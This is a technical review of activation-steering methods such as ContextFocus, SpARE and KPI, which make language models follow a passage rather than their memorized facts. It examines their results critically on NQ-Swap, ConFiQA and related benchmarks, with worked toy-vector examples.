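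The dataset's most useful feature may be that it keeps the original passage alongside each altered one. Developers could train on both, with the new answer preferred for the altered passage and the true answer preferred for the original. A model that had only learned to avoid its remembered answers would then get half the pairs wrong. Every passage in the dataset contains an answer, so examples that teach the model when to decline would have to come from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest building them from the same questions.

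## How ContextFocus steers a model's activations

Activation steering adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to a model's residual stream while the model writes its answer. Unlike Context-DPO, it doesn't change the model's weights. In January 2026, Anand and colleagues introduced ContextFocus, which uses this technique to push a model to follow the passage.

Steering assumes that some broad features of a model's behavior correspond to directions in the residual stream, so that moving the stream along a direction strengthens the matching behavior. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found such directions for behaviors like hallucination and refusal. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, one showing the behavior and the other its opposite, and averaged the differences between the resulting vectors. Following the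 context may also correspond to a direction. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) identified a single direction in one layer that encodes whether a model answers from its context or from prior knowledge. The direction came from a fine-tuned model, but it also controlled this choice in models of the same family without that fine-tuning.

### From pairs of prompts to a vector

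ContextFocus builds its vector from NQ-Swap. One of the altered passages claims that Mirai Nagasu, a figure skater, played Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*, a role that really belonged to Rob Reiner. For each such example, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on an instruction, the passage and the question, and record the residual stream at the last token.
2. Run the model on the question alone and record the same thing.
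3. Subtract the second vector from the first.

Anand and colleagues did this for 1,501 examples and averaged the differences. For each example they drew one of 20 wordings of the instruction at random, such as "Provide answers based solely on the context you are given", so that the result would not depend on one phrasing. Write s for the instruction, c for the passage, q for the question and h for the recorded vector. The steering vector is then

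v = average of [h(s, c, q) − h(q)].

Each difference also contains information specific to its example, such as Nagasu's name. This information varies from question to question and should mostly cancel in the average, so the averaged vector can't supply the answer to a new question. It presumably works by making later layers rely more on the passage.

Every layer has its own version of v. Anand and colleagues tried them one at a time on 200 held-out NQ-Swap questions and kept the layer that gave the highest Ps. This was layer 13 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 of 32 for Mistral-7B and layer 32 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B. Panickssery and colleagues also got their best results from middle layers. In Llama 2 7B the effect dropped steeply from about layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then. They warn that testing every layer with the same multiplier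 can skew the choice, since different layers may need different multipliers. Anand and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 throughout, so another layer might work better than layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B with a different multiplier.

During generation, the model's residual stream x at the chosen layer becomes

x + m × v

at every position after the last input token, with m = 2 in the main experiments. Taken literally, this rule leaves the first word of the answer unsteered, because the model predicts that word from the last input token. Yet in the Starbucks example, steering changes the first word from "Kevin" to "Brian". Unless random sampling caused the change, the software probably starts a little earlier, perhaps at the marker tokens that separate the user's message from the reply.

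### The arithmetic in three dimensions

In Llama-3.1-8B, v is a list of 4,096 numbers. The table shows an invented model with only three, run on two questions.

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Passage and question | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Instruction, passage and question | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 2) |

Subtracting the first row from the last gives (3, 1, 1) for question 1 and (3, −1, 1) for question 2. Their average is v = (3, 0, 1). The middle number moved in opposite directions for the two questions, so it cancels.

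Suppose a new prompt puts the model in the state (1, 4, 2), and the later layers make the model follow the passage only if the first number is larger than the second. Without steering, the model answers from memory because 1 is less than 4. Steering with m = 2 gives (1, 4, 2) + 2 × (3, 0, 1) = (7, 4, 4), and the model follows the passage. With m = 1, the state would be (4, 4, 3), and the model would not follow the passage because the first two numbers are equal.

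The new prompt already contains the instruction and the passage, so steering adds more of an effect that is already there. For an average example, the steered state is

h(s, c, q) + m [h(s, c, q) − h(q)] = (1 + m) h(s, c, q) − m h(q).

This has the same form as CAD's score, (1 + alpha) log p_ctx − alpha log p_pri, and both methods amplify the change that the passage makes. CAD computes that change again for every token, so its score can favor "Brian" specifically. ContextFocus computes it once, as an average over other questions, and doesn't need a second run.

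### What the vector contains

To find out which part of the prompt matters, Anand and colleagues built separate vectors for the passage and the instruction. They also built one using the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap.

| Vector | How it is built | Ps (%) | Po (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no steering | 55.50 | 22.80 |
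| Passage-only | h(c, q) − h(q) | 67.02 | 11.40 |
| Instruction-only | h(s, c, q) − h(c, q) | 64.04 | 18.05 |
| Combined (ContextFocus) | h(s, c, q) − h(q) | 75.44 | 8.00 |
| Multiple-choice | difference between two answer letters | 69.47 | 12.08 |

They conclude that contrasting the passage and the instruction jointly is critical. But at the same layer and on the same examples, the combined vector is exactly the sum of the other two:

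[h(c, q) − h(q)] + [h(s, c, q) − h(c, q)] = h(s, c, q) − h(q).

In the toy model, the passage-only vector (2, 0, 0) and the instruction-only vector (1, 0, 1) add up to (3, 0, 1). The measured gains are also nearly additive. The passage-only vector raised Ps by 11.5 points and the instruction-only vector by 8.5, a total of 20.1 before rounding, and the combined vector raised it by 19.9. There is no sign that combining the two vectors gives more than the sum of their separate gains.

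The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from that of its length. The toy vectors have lengths of 2 for the passage, 1.4 for the instruction and 3.2 for the combination, so the same multiplier pushes the model much further with the combined vector. At m = 2, the instruction-only vector moves the state (1, 4, 2) to (3, 4, 4), and the model still answers from memory. At m = 4, the state is (5, 4, 6), and the model follows the passage. The shorter vector looked worse only because the multiplier was too small for it. When Panickssery and colleagues compared behaviors, they avoided this problem by first scaling the vectors to equal length. Anand and colleagues report neither the lengths nor a separate choice of multiplier for each vector. The combined vector worked best at the setting they used, but its direction may not be better.

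The multiple-choice vector comes from pairs of prompts that both contain the passage, the question and two options, which begin "According to the context" and "Notwithstanding the context". The prompts differ only in the final letter, which selects one option. Each letter stands for the passage's answer half the time, so the effects of the letters themselves should cancel out. Since both prompts contain the passage, the vector can't just represent the passage's presence, yet it still raised Ps by 14 points. Its score was lower than ContextFocus's, which may partly reflect its settings, since layer 12 was chosen using only 45 questions.

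ContextFocus builds its vector by comparing two kinds of input, regardless of what the model goes on to answer. With an instruction and an altered passage, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gives the passage's answer to only 55.5% of NQ-Swap questions. So the model was probably about to answer from memory in many of the runs meant to represent faithfulness, and Anand and colleagues did not filter these out.

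Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-tested ContextFocus in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* and found smaller gains. They did filter the examples for their own steering vector, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly from memory but answered with the false alternative when given the altered passage. To check how much of this vector comes from the conflict, they built other vectors from passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant. On MacNoise, another set of altered passages, the model gave only the passage's answer 27.4% of the time without steering. Steering toward the context raised this to 44.5% with the vector from conflicting passages, 34.0% with the one from irrelevant passages and 31.2% with the one from agreeing passages.

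These vectors point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. Much of the effect of adding a passage is evidently the same for any passage. The smaller part that depends on the conflict seems to account for much of the vector's usefulness. On CounterFact, a set of single altered facts, the vectors from irrelevant and agreeing passages made the model follow its context less often than it did without steering.

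### How strongly to steer

Anand and colleagues varied the multiplier on Llama-3.1-8B and measured looping, the immediate repetition of a phrase of one to three tokens. The last column gives the share of outputs whose weighted repetition score exceeded 5%, the level above which they treat looping as visible.

| Multiplier | Ps (%) | Po (%) | Reluctance ratio (%) | Visibly looping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
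| 0 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 17.1 | 52.9 |

Ps is highest at m = 2. The reluctance ratio is slightly better at m = 3, even though the model follows the passage 13.5 points less often there. The ratio excludes responses that contain neither answer, and these make up at least 37% of responses at m = 3. Looping accounts for only a small part of them. In the Starbucks example, the model at m = 3 writes "Brian Nic" and stops, which a search for the full name would count as a failure. Even at m = 2, steering halves the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on ConFiQA, from 31.2 tokens to 15.6, partly because the model no longer adds remarks about what the passage got wrong.

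The paper is inconsistent about which dataset this is. The table's caption and one appendix give NQ-Swap, with 737 held-out examples, but another appendix describes 1,000 samples from ConFiQA's QA subset. The scores suggest it is ConFiQA. The sweep starts at a Ps of 36.1%, and elsewhere in the paper Ps without steering is 35.27% on QA and 55.50% on NQ-Swap. The looping share of 0.2% at m = 2 also fits 1,000 outputs but not 737, where one looping output would round to 0.1% and two to 0.3%.

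If the sweep used ConFiQA, Anand and colleagues chose the multiplier on the same benchmark they use for their main results. This probably inflates those results very little, since they tried only five values and m = 2 scored more than 10 points higher than the next best.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory of why Ps rises and then falls. They proved that, in a simplified language model, most tokens become more likely up to a peak and then less likely as the multiplier grows, while a few keep becoming more likely. They observed the same pattern in eleven real models.

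They also worked out that in real transformers, only the steering vector's direction matters once the multiplier is very large, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the logits. In the toy model, m = 100 turns the state (1, 4, 2) into (301, 4, 102) and the state (2, 1, 0) into (302, 1, 100). After rescaling, the two are almost the same, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. A steering vector without any names in it can't keep favoring "Brian" at such large multipliers. If the model also predicts nearly the same token at every step, it will repeat itself, which fits the looping at m = 4.

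The height and position of the peak depend on the prompt, so no single multiplier suits every question. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs would benefit from stronger steering. Their looping measure is a narrow test of quality. It stays below one in a thousand on all three ConFiQA subsets at m = 2, but it would not detect a truncated name or a fluent mistake. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, even slight steering makes the model worse at predicting its training text, by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the multiplier. Real models showed the same pattern on web text, so steering probably does some general harm even where the output looks fluent.

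### Steering a 70-billion-parameter model

ContextFocus also works on Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives Ps in percent, with and without the opinion-and-instruction prompt.

| Prompt and steering | QA | MR subset | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 47.27 | 37.07 | 28.77 |
| Plain prompt, steered | 65.93 | 47.27 | 40.93 |
| Opinion-and-instruction prompt | 64.00 | 52.07 | 50.60 |
| Opinion-and-instruction prompt, steered | 74.73 | 54.47 | 53.40 |

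With the plain prompt, steering added 18.7 points on QA and cut the memory-answer rate from 36.33% to 14.40%. Rewording the prompt without steering did almost as well on QA and beat steering on the multi-hop subsets, by 4.8 points on MR and 9.7 on MC. Adding steering to the reworded prompt gained another 10.7 points on QA, but less than 3 points each on MR and MC.

The larger model's gain on QA is about half of what the 8B model gained with the plain prompt. One possible reason is that the multiplier was not adjusted for the larger model. Anand and colleagues published a sweep only for the 8B model, and a multiplier of 2 may not be best for a different vector and model.

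### When the passage lacks the answer

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B is given a short passage about the first Harry Potter book and asked what role the prophecy plays in the fifth, *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. Without steering, the model retells the plot from memory. At m = 2 it answers "There is no prophecy in the provided text", and at m = 1 it answers similarly. At m = 3 it says there is a prophecy about a boy born from "mother's mother's mother's" and keeps repeating the word.

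This is surprising because the vector was not built from examples of declining to answer: NQ-Swap's altered passages supply a replacement answer. The instructions may be the cause, since several of the 20 wordings tell the model to use only the passage. Running the same question with the passage-only and instruction-only vectors would test this.

Steering can also make the model answer a question it would otherwise decline. In another example, the passage states that *Oppenheimer* won Best Picture at the 2024 Oscars. The unsteered model replies that it has no information about the ceremony, while the steered model names the film. In both examples, steering produced the response that the passage supports. However, the examples are hand-picked, and Anand and colleagues did not measure how often steered models decline when they should.

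### How many examples does the vector need?

Anand and colleagues describe ContextFocus as data-efficient because it needs about 1,500 examples, while they trained Context-DPO on 13,500. To support this, they built vectors from sets of 1,500 to 13,500 ConFiQA examples. The vectors from the smallest and largest sets had a cosine similarity of 0.99987, an angle of less than one degree. The scores also hardly changed, but they were far below those in the main results. The table shows Ps in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

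| Source of the vector | QA | MR subset | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.27 | 30.20 | 12.47 |
| 1,501 NQ-Swap examples (main results) | 70.87 | 54.47 | 53.33 |
| 1,500 ConFiQA examples | 55.2 | 43.5 | 25.6 |
| 13,500 ConFiQA examples | 55.1 | 43.6 | 25.6 |

On ConFiQA, a vector built from ConFiQA itself scores 16 points lower on QA and 28 points lower on MC than one built from another dataset, and it scores below Context-DPO on all three subsets. The paper does not explain why the ConFiQA vector does worse than the other vector, though one would expect it to do better.

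The convergence test shows that 1,500 examples are enough to estimate the average difference for ConFiQA. But an average becomes stable with enough examples even if the individual differences point in many directions, so the test doesn't show that the average is a good steering vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 datasets about the behavior of AI assistants and found that it was more reliable where the individual differences agreed more closely. Anand and colleagues report how well their averages agree with one another, but not how well the individual differences do.

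The ConFiQA vector seems to steer too weakly at its usual multiplier, which may explain part of the gap. On QA, the vector from 1,500 ConFiQA examples has a Ps of 55.2% and a Po of 17.6%. In the multiplier sweep, which probably used the same subset, the standard vector had a similar Po of 17.7% at m = 1, with a Ps of 60.3%. At m = 3, where steering was too strong, its Po was only 5.9%. A larger multiplier might therefore recover some of the ConFiQA vector's loss. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the best multiplier depends on the data used to build the vector. In its tests, vectors from more examples tolerated stronger steering.

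The ConFiQA vector may be weak because Llama-3.1-8B, without steering, follows ConFiQA's passages much less often than it follows NQ-Swap's. If most of the runs with a passage end in an answer from memory, their average activations will contain less of whatever makes a model follow the text. Applying Lou and colleagues' filter, which keeps only examples where the model gave the passage's answer, would test this directly.

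The source text may matter in other ways too. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) points out that researchers usually treat the source text and token position as setup details, and studies how these choices affect steering. Braun compared vectors built from seven types of prompt and found that they had different directions but performed similarly, so the choice of prompt does not always produce a gap as large as the one here.

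The claim of data efficiency therefore has less support than the convergence test suggests. Anand and colleagues did not test vectors from fewer than 1,500 examples or measure how well Context-DPO performs when trained on only 1,500. Their results do show that adding more ConFiQA examples brings no benefit and the choice of dataset can matter far more than its size.

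## Whether steering works on other models, datasets and tasks

Steering usually moves a model in the intended direction, but how far depends heavily on the setup, and several methods make some correct answers wrong. The ContextFocus paper reported a 20-point rise in Llama-3.1-8B's context-answer rate on NQ-Swap. Lou and colleagues re-ran the method on four models in October 2026 and measured gains of 3 to 7 points. They also proposed their own steering vector and tried it on retrieval, conversation and instruction-following tasks. Other researchers have tested steering through sparse features, on programming problems and with long inputs.

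### One direction between memory and the passage

Lou and colleagues build their vector from pairs of prompts. One prompt contains only a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" The other puts a false passage, such as a sentence naming Lyon as the capital, before the same question. The filter described in the last section keeps only questions that the model answers correctly from memory in five different wordings. This ensures that each pair contrasts a response from memory with one from the passage.

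ContextFocus tries every layer and keeps the one with the best score. Lou and colleagues instead look for the layer where the two kinds of prompt differ most. At each layer, they average the residual stream at the last token over the question-only prompts, do the same for the prompts with a passage, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. They choose the layer with the lowest similarity, which is layer 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. They rule out the final layer if the difference there only reflects the answer that the model has already settled on. The steering vector is

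v = average of h(q) − average of h(c, q)

where c is the passage and q the question. It points from the passage toward memory, so a positive multiplier favors memory and a negative one favors the passage. This is the reverse of ContextFocus's sign.

In the invented three-number model from the last section, the question-only prompts average (1, 2, 0.5) and the prompts with a passage average (3, 2, 0.5). The two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and v is (−2, 0, 0). With m = −2, the state (1, 4, 2), which led to an answer from memory, becomes (5, 4, 2). The model now follows the passage because the first number is larger than the second.

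Lou and colleagues add the vector only once, at the final token of the prompt. The vector directly affects only the first word of the answer. It affects later words through that first word and through attention to the edited position. ContextFocus adds its vector again at every new token.

### Why ContextFocus gained less in the re-test

Lou and colleagues count a response as following the passage only if its first 256 tokens contain the passage's answer and not the memorized one. By this measure, ContextFocus gained 5.4 to 7.4 points on NQ-Swap and 3.3 to 4.2 on MacNoise.

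The strict count is an obvious possible explanation, but it could either raise or lower the gain. Under it, a steered response that mentions both answers no longer counts as a success. But steering also often removes a remark about what the passage got wrong, and that change adds to the gain only under the strict count.

The prompt is a more likely cause. ContextFocus's vector combines the effects of a passage and an instruction to use it, but Lou and colleagues' prompts for NQ-Swap contain no such instruction. If they also left it out when building the vector, they tested something close to the passage-only vector, which gained 11.5 points in Anand and colleagues' experiment. Adding the vector at one token instead of all tokens, or choosing another layer or multiplier, could have weakened the effect further. The test questions may also have been harder, because Lou and colleagues use only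 questions the model answers correctly from memory.

The re-test paper doesn't report the layer, multiplier or instruction used for ContextFocus, so these causes can't be separated. The re-test confirms that the method works on models it was not designed around, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But a 20-point gain can't be expected without tuning the method for the specific model and prompt.

### How the steering methods compare

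Lou and colleagues compared their vector with eight other methods. One, CSKS, comes from *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) and shifts a model's output using small proxy models. JUICE intervenes on attention heads, CK-PLUG changes token probabilities during decoding, and SpARE edits sparse features (explained below). The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap responses that contained only the passage's answer.

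| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| ContextFocus | 56.8 | 42.3 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| CSKS | 57.2 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 56.8 |
| JUICE | 54.5 | 48.4 | 66.9 | 58.3 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.4 | 55.2 | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| SpARE | 52.7 | 54.4 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | 55.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 60.2 |

Averaged over the four models, Lou and colleagues' vector gained about 13 points, while SpARE, CK-PLUG, JUICE and CSKS each gained between 10 and 12, and ContextFocus gained 6. The paper bolds its own 55.5% for Llama-3.1-8B as the best result in the column, although ContextFocus and CSKS both scored higher.

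The ranking also depends on small choices, such as where in a layer the vector is added. Lou and colleagues add theirs at the end. When they added it halfway through, after attention but before the MLP, the score rose from 60.2% to 71.1% on Mistral-7B and from 55.5% to 59.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 65.4% to 53.2% on Gemma-2-9B. These changes are as large as most of the differences between methods, so the table is weak evidence that any one method is best.

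### More evidence works better than steering

Lou and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence in the prompt. At level 1, Llama-3.1-8B answered 49.4% of NQ-Swap questions with only the passage's answer without steering, and 55.5% with it. Strengthening the evidence to level 8 raised the unsteered model to 73.5%, a gain of 24 points, about four times the gain from steering at level 1. Steering also helped less when the evidence was stronger, adding 6.1 points at level 1, 0.6 at level 4 and 1.3 at level 8.

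The paper doesn't define these levels, but it labels them 1, 2, 4 and 8, which suggests the number of supporting passages or the number of times the false claim appears. If so, a system that can retrieve several documents supporting the same answer may have little need for steering, but repetition would also make a false claim more persuasive.

Steering toward memory still worked at every level. At level 8, it raised the share of responses that gave only the memorized answer from 17.1% to 47.9%.

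### What happens when steering is too strong

The previous section cited a gain from 27.4% to 44.5% on MacNoise for Lou and colleagues' vector, but in their main comparison the same model scores only 32.8% with steering. An appendix table that varies the multiplier for a vector built from NQ-Swap counts only "valid" responses, which may explain part of the difference.

On MacNoise, the unsteered model produced 1,047 valid responses, 27.3% of which gave only the passage's answer. At the chosen multiplier of −1.4, the rate rose to 43.8%, but only 706 responses were valid, so the number of passage answers rose only from about 286 to 309. Counting the missing responses as failures reduces the gain from 16 points to 2. On ParaConflict, a set of synthetic conflicts, the rate rose from 81.8% to 98.8%, but the number of passage answers fell from about 1,400 to 1,280. On MemoTrap, the test with altered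 proverbs, steering produced a real improvement, with the number rising from about 188 to 331.

The paper doesn't explain what makes a response invalid. Steering may have made the outputs incoherent, since slightly stronger steering on MacNoise, at −1.6, left only 147 valid responses. Or the run may have been interrupted. In either case, the appendix does not support the claim that performance is stable at neighboring strengths.

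### Transfer to retrieval, conversations and rules

A vector built from NQ-Swap also worked on other conflict datasets, though unevenly. On CounterFact, it added 25 points for Gemma-2-9B but less than one point for Llama-3.1-8B. On MacNoise, it beat a vector built from MacNoise on three of the four models. ContextFocus likewise did best on ConFiQA with examples from a different dataset.

Lou and colleagues then applied the same vector to seven more complex benchmarks. RGB supplies up to three retrieved passages that support a false answer, and CRAG supplies web snippets that may be outdated or only partly relevant. LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval test whether a model can use earlier parts of a conversation. IFEval and FollowBench test whether it follows instructions about length, format and content. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores in percent.

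| Benchmark | No steering | ContextFocus | Lou and colleagues' vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 | 69.0 | 82.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| IFEval | 33.6 | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 | 13.1 | 14.9 |

The large gain is on RGB, which resembles the data used to build the vector. RGB has only 100 questions, so ContextFocus's gain there amounts to seven more correct answers. CRAG is closer to the conditions of a deployed retrieval system. On CRAG, Lou and colleagues' vector raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points across the four models, which is at most about a dozen more correct answers on 500 questions.

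The conversation results are more interesting, because they mostly involve no clash between the prompt and a memorized fact. Qwen3-8B's score on LoCoMo-Plus rose from 28.2% to 45.4%. In one LoCoMo-Plus example, the unsteered Llama model gives generic advice about a canceled restaurant visit, and the steered model connects it to the user's anxiety. The vector may therefore encourage use of the prompt in general, which would fit the earlier finding that vectors built from irrelevant passages point in nearly the same direction. (The examples for these tasks list positive multipliers, which by the paper's definition favor memory, so the sign was probably reversed.)

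Other directions transfer poorly. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) studied whether a model is more likely to follow a false claim when it is stated confidently. Some prompts state that grass is "definitely purple", while others call this an unverified rumor. They found a direction that separates the two wordings, then swapped the activation along it between matching prompts. On questions about what objects are made of, swapping along a direction learned from such questions closed 57% of the gap between how often Qwen2.5-7B followed confident claims and how often it followed doubtful ones. Using a direction learned from the color questions closed only 9%.

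They also tested directions learned from facts about countries on facts about states, and the reverse. These directions separated the two wordings almost perfectly, but changing the activation along them at a single layer hardly affected the answers, so a direction that can be used to detect a difference in a model's activations may not work for steering.

### Lost answers and failed cases

Lou and colleagues measured side effects on questions that the unsteered model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted its memory. Steering toward the passage lowered accuracy from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7% on four datasets. Choosing the questions this way makes some of the drop unavoidable, because accuracy can't rise above 100% and the test leaves out wrong answers that steering might correct. But losing 8 to 15 of every 100 correct answers is a serious drawback if most passages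 in a system don't contradict the model's memory.

Steering also fails on some conflicts. One altered passage makes Kentucky the country that borders both Belarus and Romania, and the model keeps answering "Ukraine" even at the strongest setting tried. In another, the *Titanic* sinks in Saint Petersburg instead of the North Atlantic Ocean, and the steered model answers "Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean". When asked which college the characters of *Gossip Girl* attend, the model switches from Yale to the name of their high school but never gives the passage's answer, St Pancras International. In all three cases, the replacement makes no sense as an answer, so these failures don't necessarily mean the vector is flawed.

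### Steering with sparse features

A steering vector built from averages may mix several effects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts the residual stream h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from z. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + gamma × (number of nonzero entries in z)

where gamma sets how strongly the autoencoder favors short descriptions. Each entry of z is a feature, and each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. An experimenter can strengthen a feature by adding its direction to h, just as with any steering vector.

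SpARE, from *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), selects features by their mutual information with the model's behavior, which measures how well a feature's activity predicts whether the model will follow the passage. Suppose the model follows the passage half the time. A feature that is active in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others carries about 0.28 bits of information, while one that is active equally often in both carries none. SpARE adds the features associated with the desired behavior and removes those associated with the opposite behavior. In its original tests, SpARE beat CAD, especially when steering toward memory.

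Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that many of the features SpARE selects are redundant. On Gemma-2-9B, strengthening a single feature sometimes corrected more answers than using all the features SpARE selected in a layer. A feature may correlate with the model following the passage only because another feature activates it.

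The KPI method strengthens candidate features one at a time and records which others become more active. It then keeps the features that many candidates activate, up to the layer where they have the strongest effect. This leaves 8 to 15 features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also criticizes selection by rank but recommends the opposite correction, adding low-ranked features that resemble the selected ones.

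Llama-3.1-8B answered some NQ-Swap questions from memory rather than from the passage. KPI corrected 50.7% of these answers, SpARE 48.8% and CAD 14.7%. KPI's reported 18% improvement over the best earlier SAE method is relative. Its average gain over SpARE is 10 percentage points, and more than half of the total gain across six comparisons comes from one of them, Gemma-2-9B on MacNoise.

Testing only on failures also can't show whether a method makes correct answers wrong. In a separate test on questions without a conflict, SpARE lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 99.0% to 84.5%, while KPI lowered it to 98.0%.

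Whether the features transfer matters more for practical use. Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied the features selected on NQ-Swap or MacNoise to FaithEval's fabricated passages. The table gives accuracy, the percentage of answers that match the passage.

| Method and source of the features | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| SpARE, NQ-Swap | 22.4 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
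| SpARE, MacNoise | 20.0 | 11.1 | 60.4 |
| KPI, NQ-Swap | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| KPI, MacNoise | 61.2 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

SpARE made both Llama models much worse than no steering, although it had corrected about half or more of their failures on the datasets its features came from. KPI improved every model by 6 to 13 points. A good score on NQ-Swap is therefore poor evidence that a steering method will work on a different kind of passage.

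The number of steered tokens matters too. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B only at the last token of the prompt, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 64% with both SpARE and KPI. When they steered every token with SpARE, the score fell to 26%, about what guessing would achieve, and the model produced fragments of web addresses. With KPI, the score was still 63%. Both methods require SAEs for a series of neighboring layers, which the researchers could not find for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

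### Code that relies on outdated functions

Programming is a natural use for context-faithful models because libraries change after training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that Python had removed a function or operator, or had renamed a function. They invented these changes to target whatever the model had used in its first solution. All three models mostly kept using the old code.

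Steering toward the prompt changed few of these responses. On the HumanEval+ programming problems, it succeeded in 10.5% to 17.1% of the cases where the model had not already complied, and on MBPP+ in 5.7% to 23.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate on both. A steering vector from question answering succeeded on code in only 1.2% to 9.2% of cases. These rates may overstate success, because when a function has been removed, a response that omits it counts as a success whether or not the program works.

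The result may be due more to this vector than to code. Bae and colleagues compute the average change that a conflicting statement causes and keep the part that helps a classifier predict the model's choice. Their formula subtracts this part to steer the model toward the statement, whereas ContextFocus adds such a change. If Bae and colleagues' software follows the formula, it may have weakened the effect of the statement they wanted the model to follow.

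### Steering can draw attention away from the relevant words

A model that has to follow a passage must first find the right words in it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, showed how steering can interfere with this. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. If steering adds m × r to the query, the score of token j changes by

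m × (r · k_j) / √d

where k_j is the token's key and d the length of the vectors. An equal change to all scores would cancel in the softmax, so only the differences between tokens matter.

If a relevant token has a score of 4 and an irrelevant one a score of 2, they get 88% and 12% of the attention. Steering that adds 0.5 to the first score and 3 to the second reduces the relevant token's share to 38%. In one of the paper's examples, a model steered toward power-seeking language generates the false statement that a math problem does not include the price of a pizza.

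Steering reduces accuracy more as the input gets longer. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik steered Llama-3.1-8B to put its responses in quotation marks while it searched for a fact hidden in a long text. In texts of about 16,000 tokens, it found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering and 72.6% of the time with steered queries. Their method, SKOP, removes the parts of the steering vector that pull attention from important tokens toward unimportant ones, and raised the figure to 88.2%.

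ContextFocus may not have the same problem. The analysis covers vectors added to queries, but ContextFocus adds its vector to the residual stream, which also changes keys, values and MLP outputs. A residual-stream method in the same study did cut accuracy on school-level math problems from 75.2% to 14.0%, but it steered every layer, and ContextFocus steers only one. The vector's purpose matters too. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that their best features increased attention to the passage's answer in most heads of a later layer. Steering toward the passage may therefore help a model find the answer in a short text, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does so in a long one.

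### Steering toward a false passage

Nearly all of these experiments steer models toward passages that were deliberately made false, and count the false answer as a success. In one of Lou and colleagues' RGB examples, steering changes the model's answer about who won the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the benchmark scores this as an improvement. Zhang, Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the model should follow the retrieved evidence. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* objects that always relying on the context is not enough when its quality varies.

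Shih and colleagues come closest to measuring the danger. When the prompt called a false claim about color an unverified rumor, Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim only 14% of the time. Adding their authority vector raised this to 76%, so steering can override a warning that usually works without it. Their vector encodes authority rather than a general preference for the passage, so ContextFocus might behave differently.

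Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, score steered models against the true answer when some of the evidence is misinformation. Their steering vector improved accuracy, but it encourages the model to weigh several pieces of evidence more evenly rather than to favor a passage over its memory.

Reversing the sign of Lou and colleagues' vector steers the model toward its memory, which can also protect against false passages. On NQ-Swap, this raised the share of responses with only the original answer from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma-2-9B and from 46.5% to 54.6% for Qwen3-8B. However, the vector can't be used to determine whether the passage or the model's memory is more trustworthy, so someone must decide that first.

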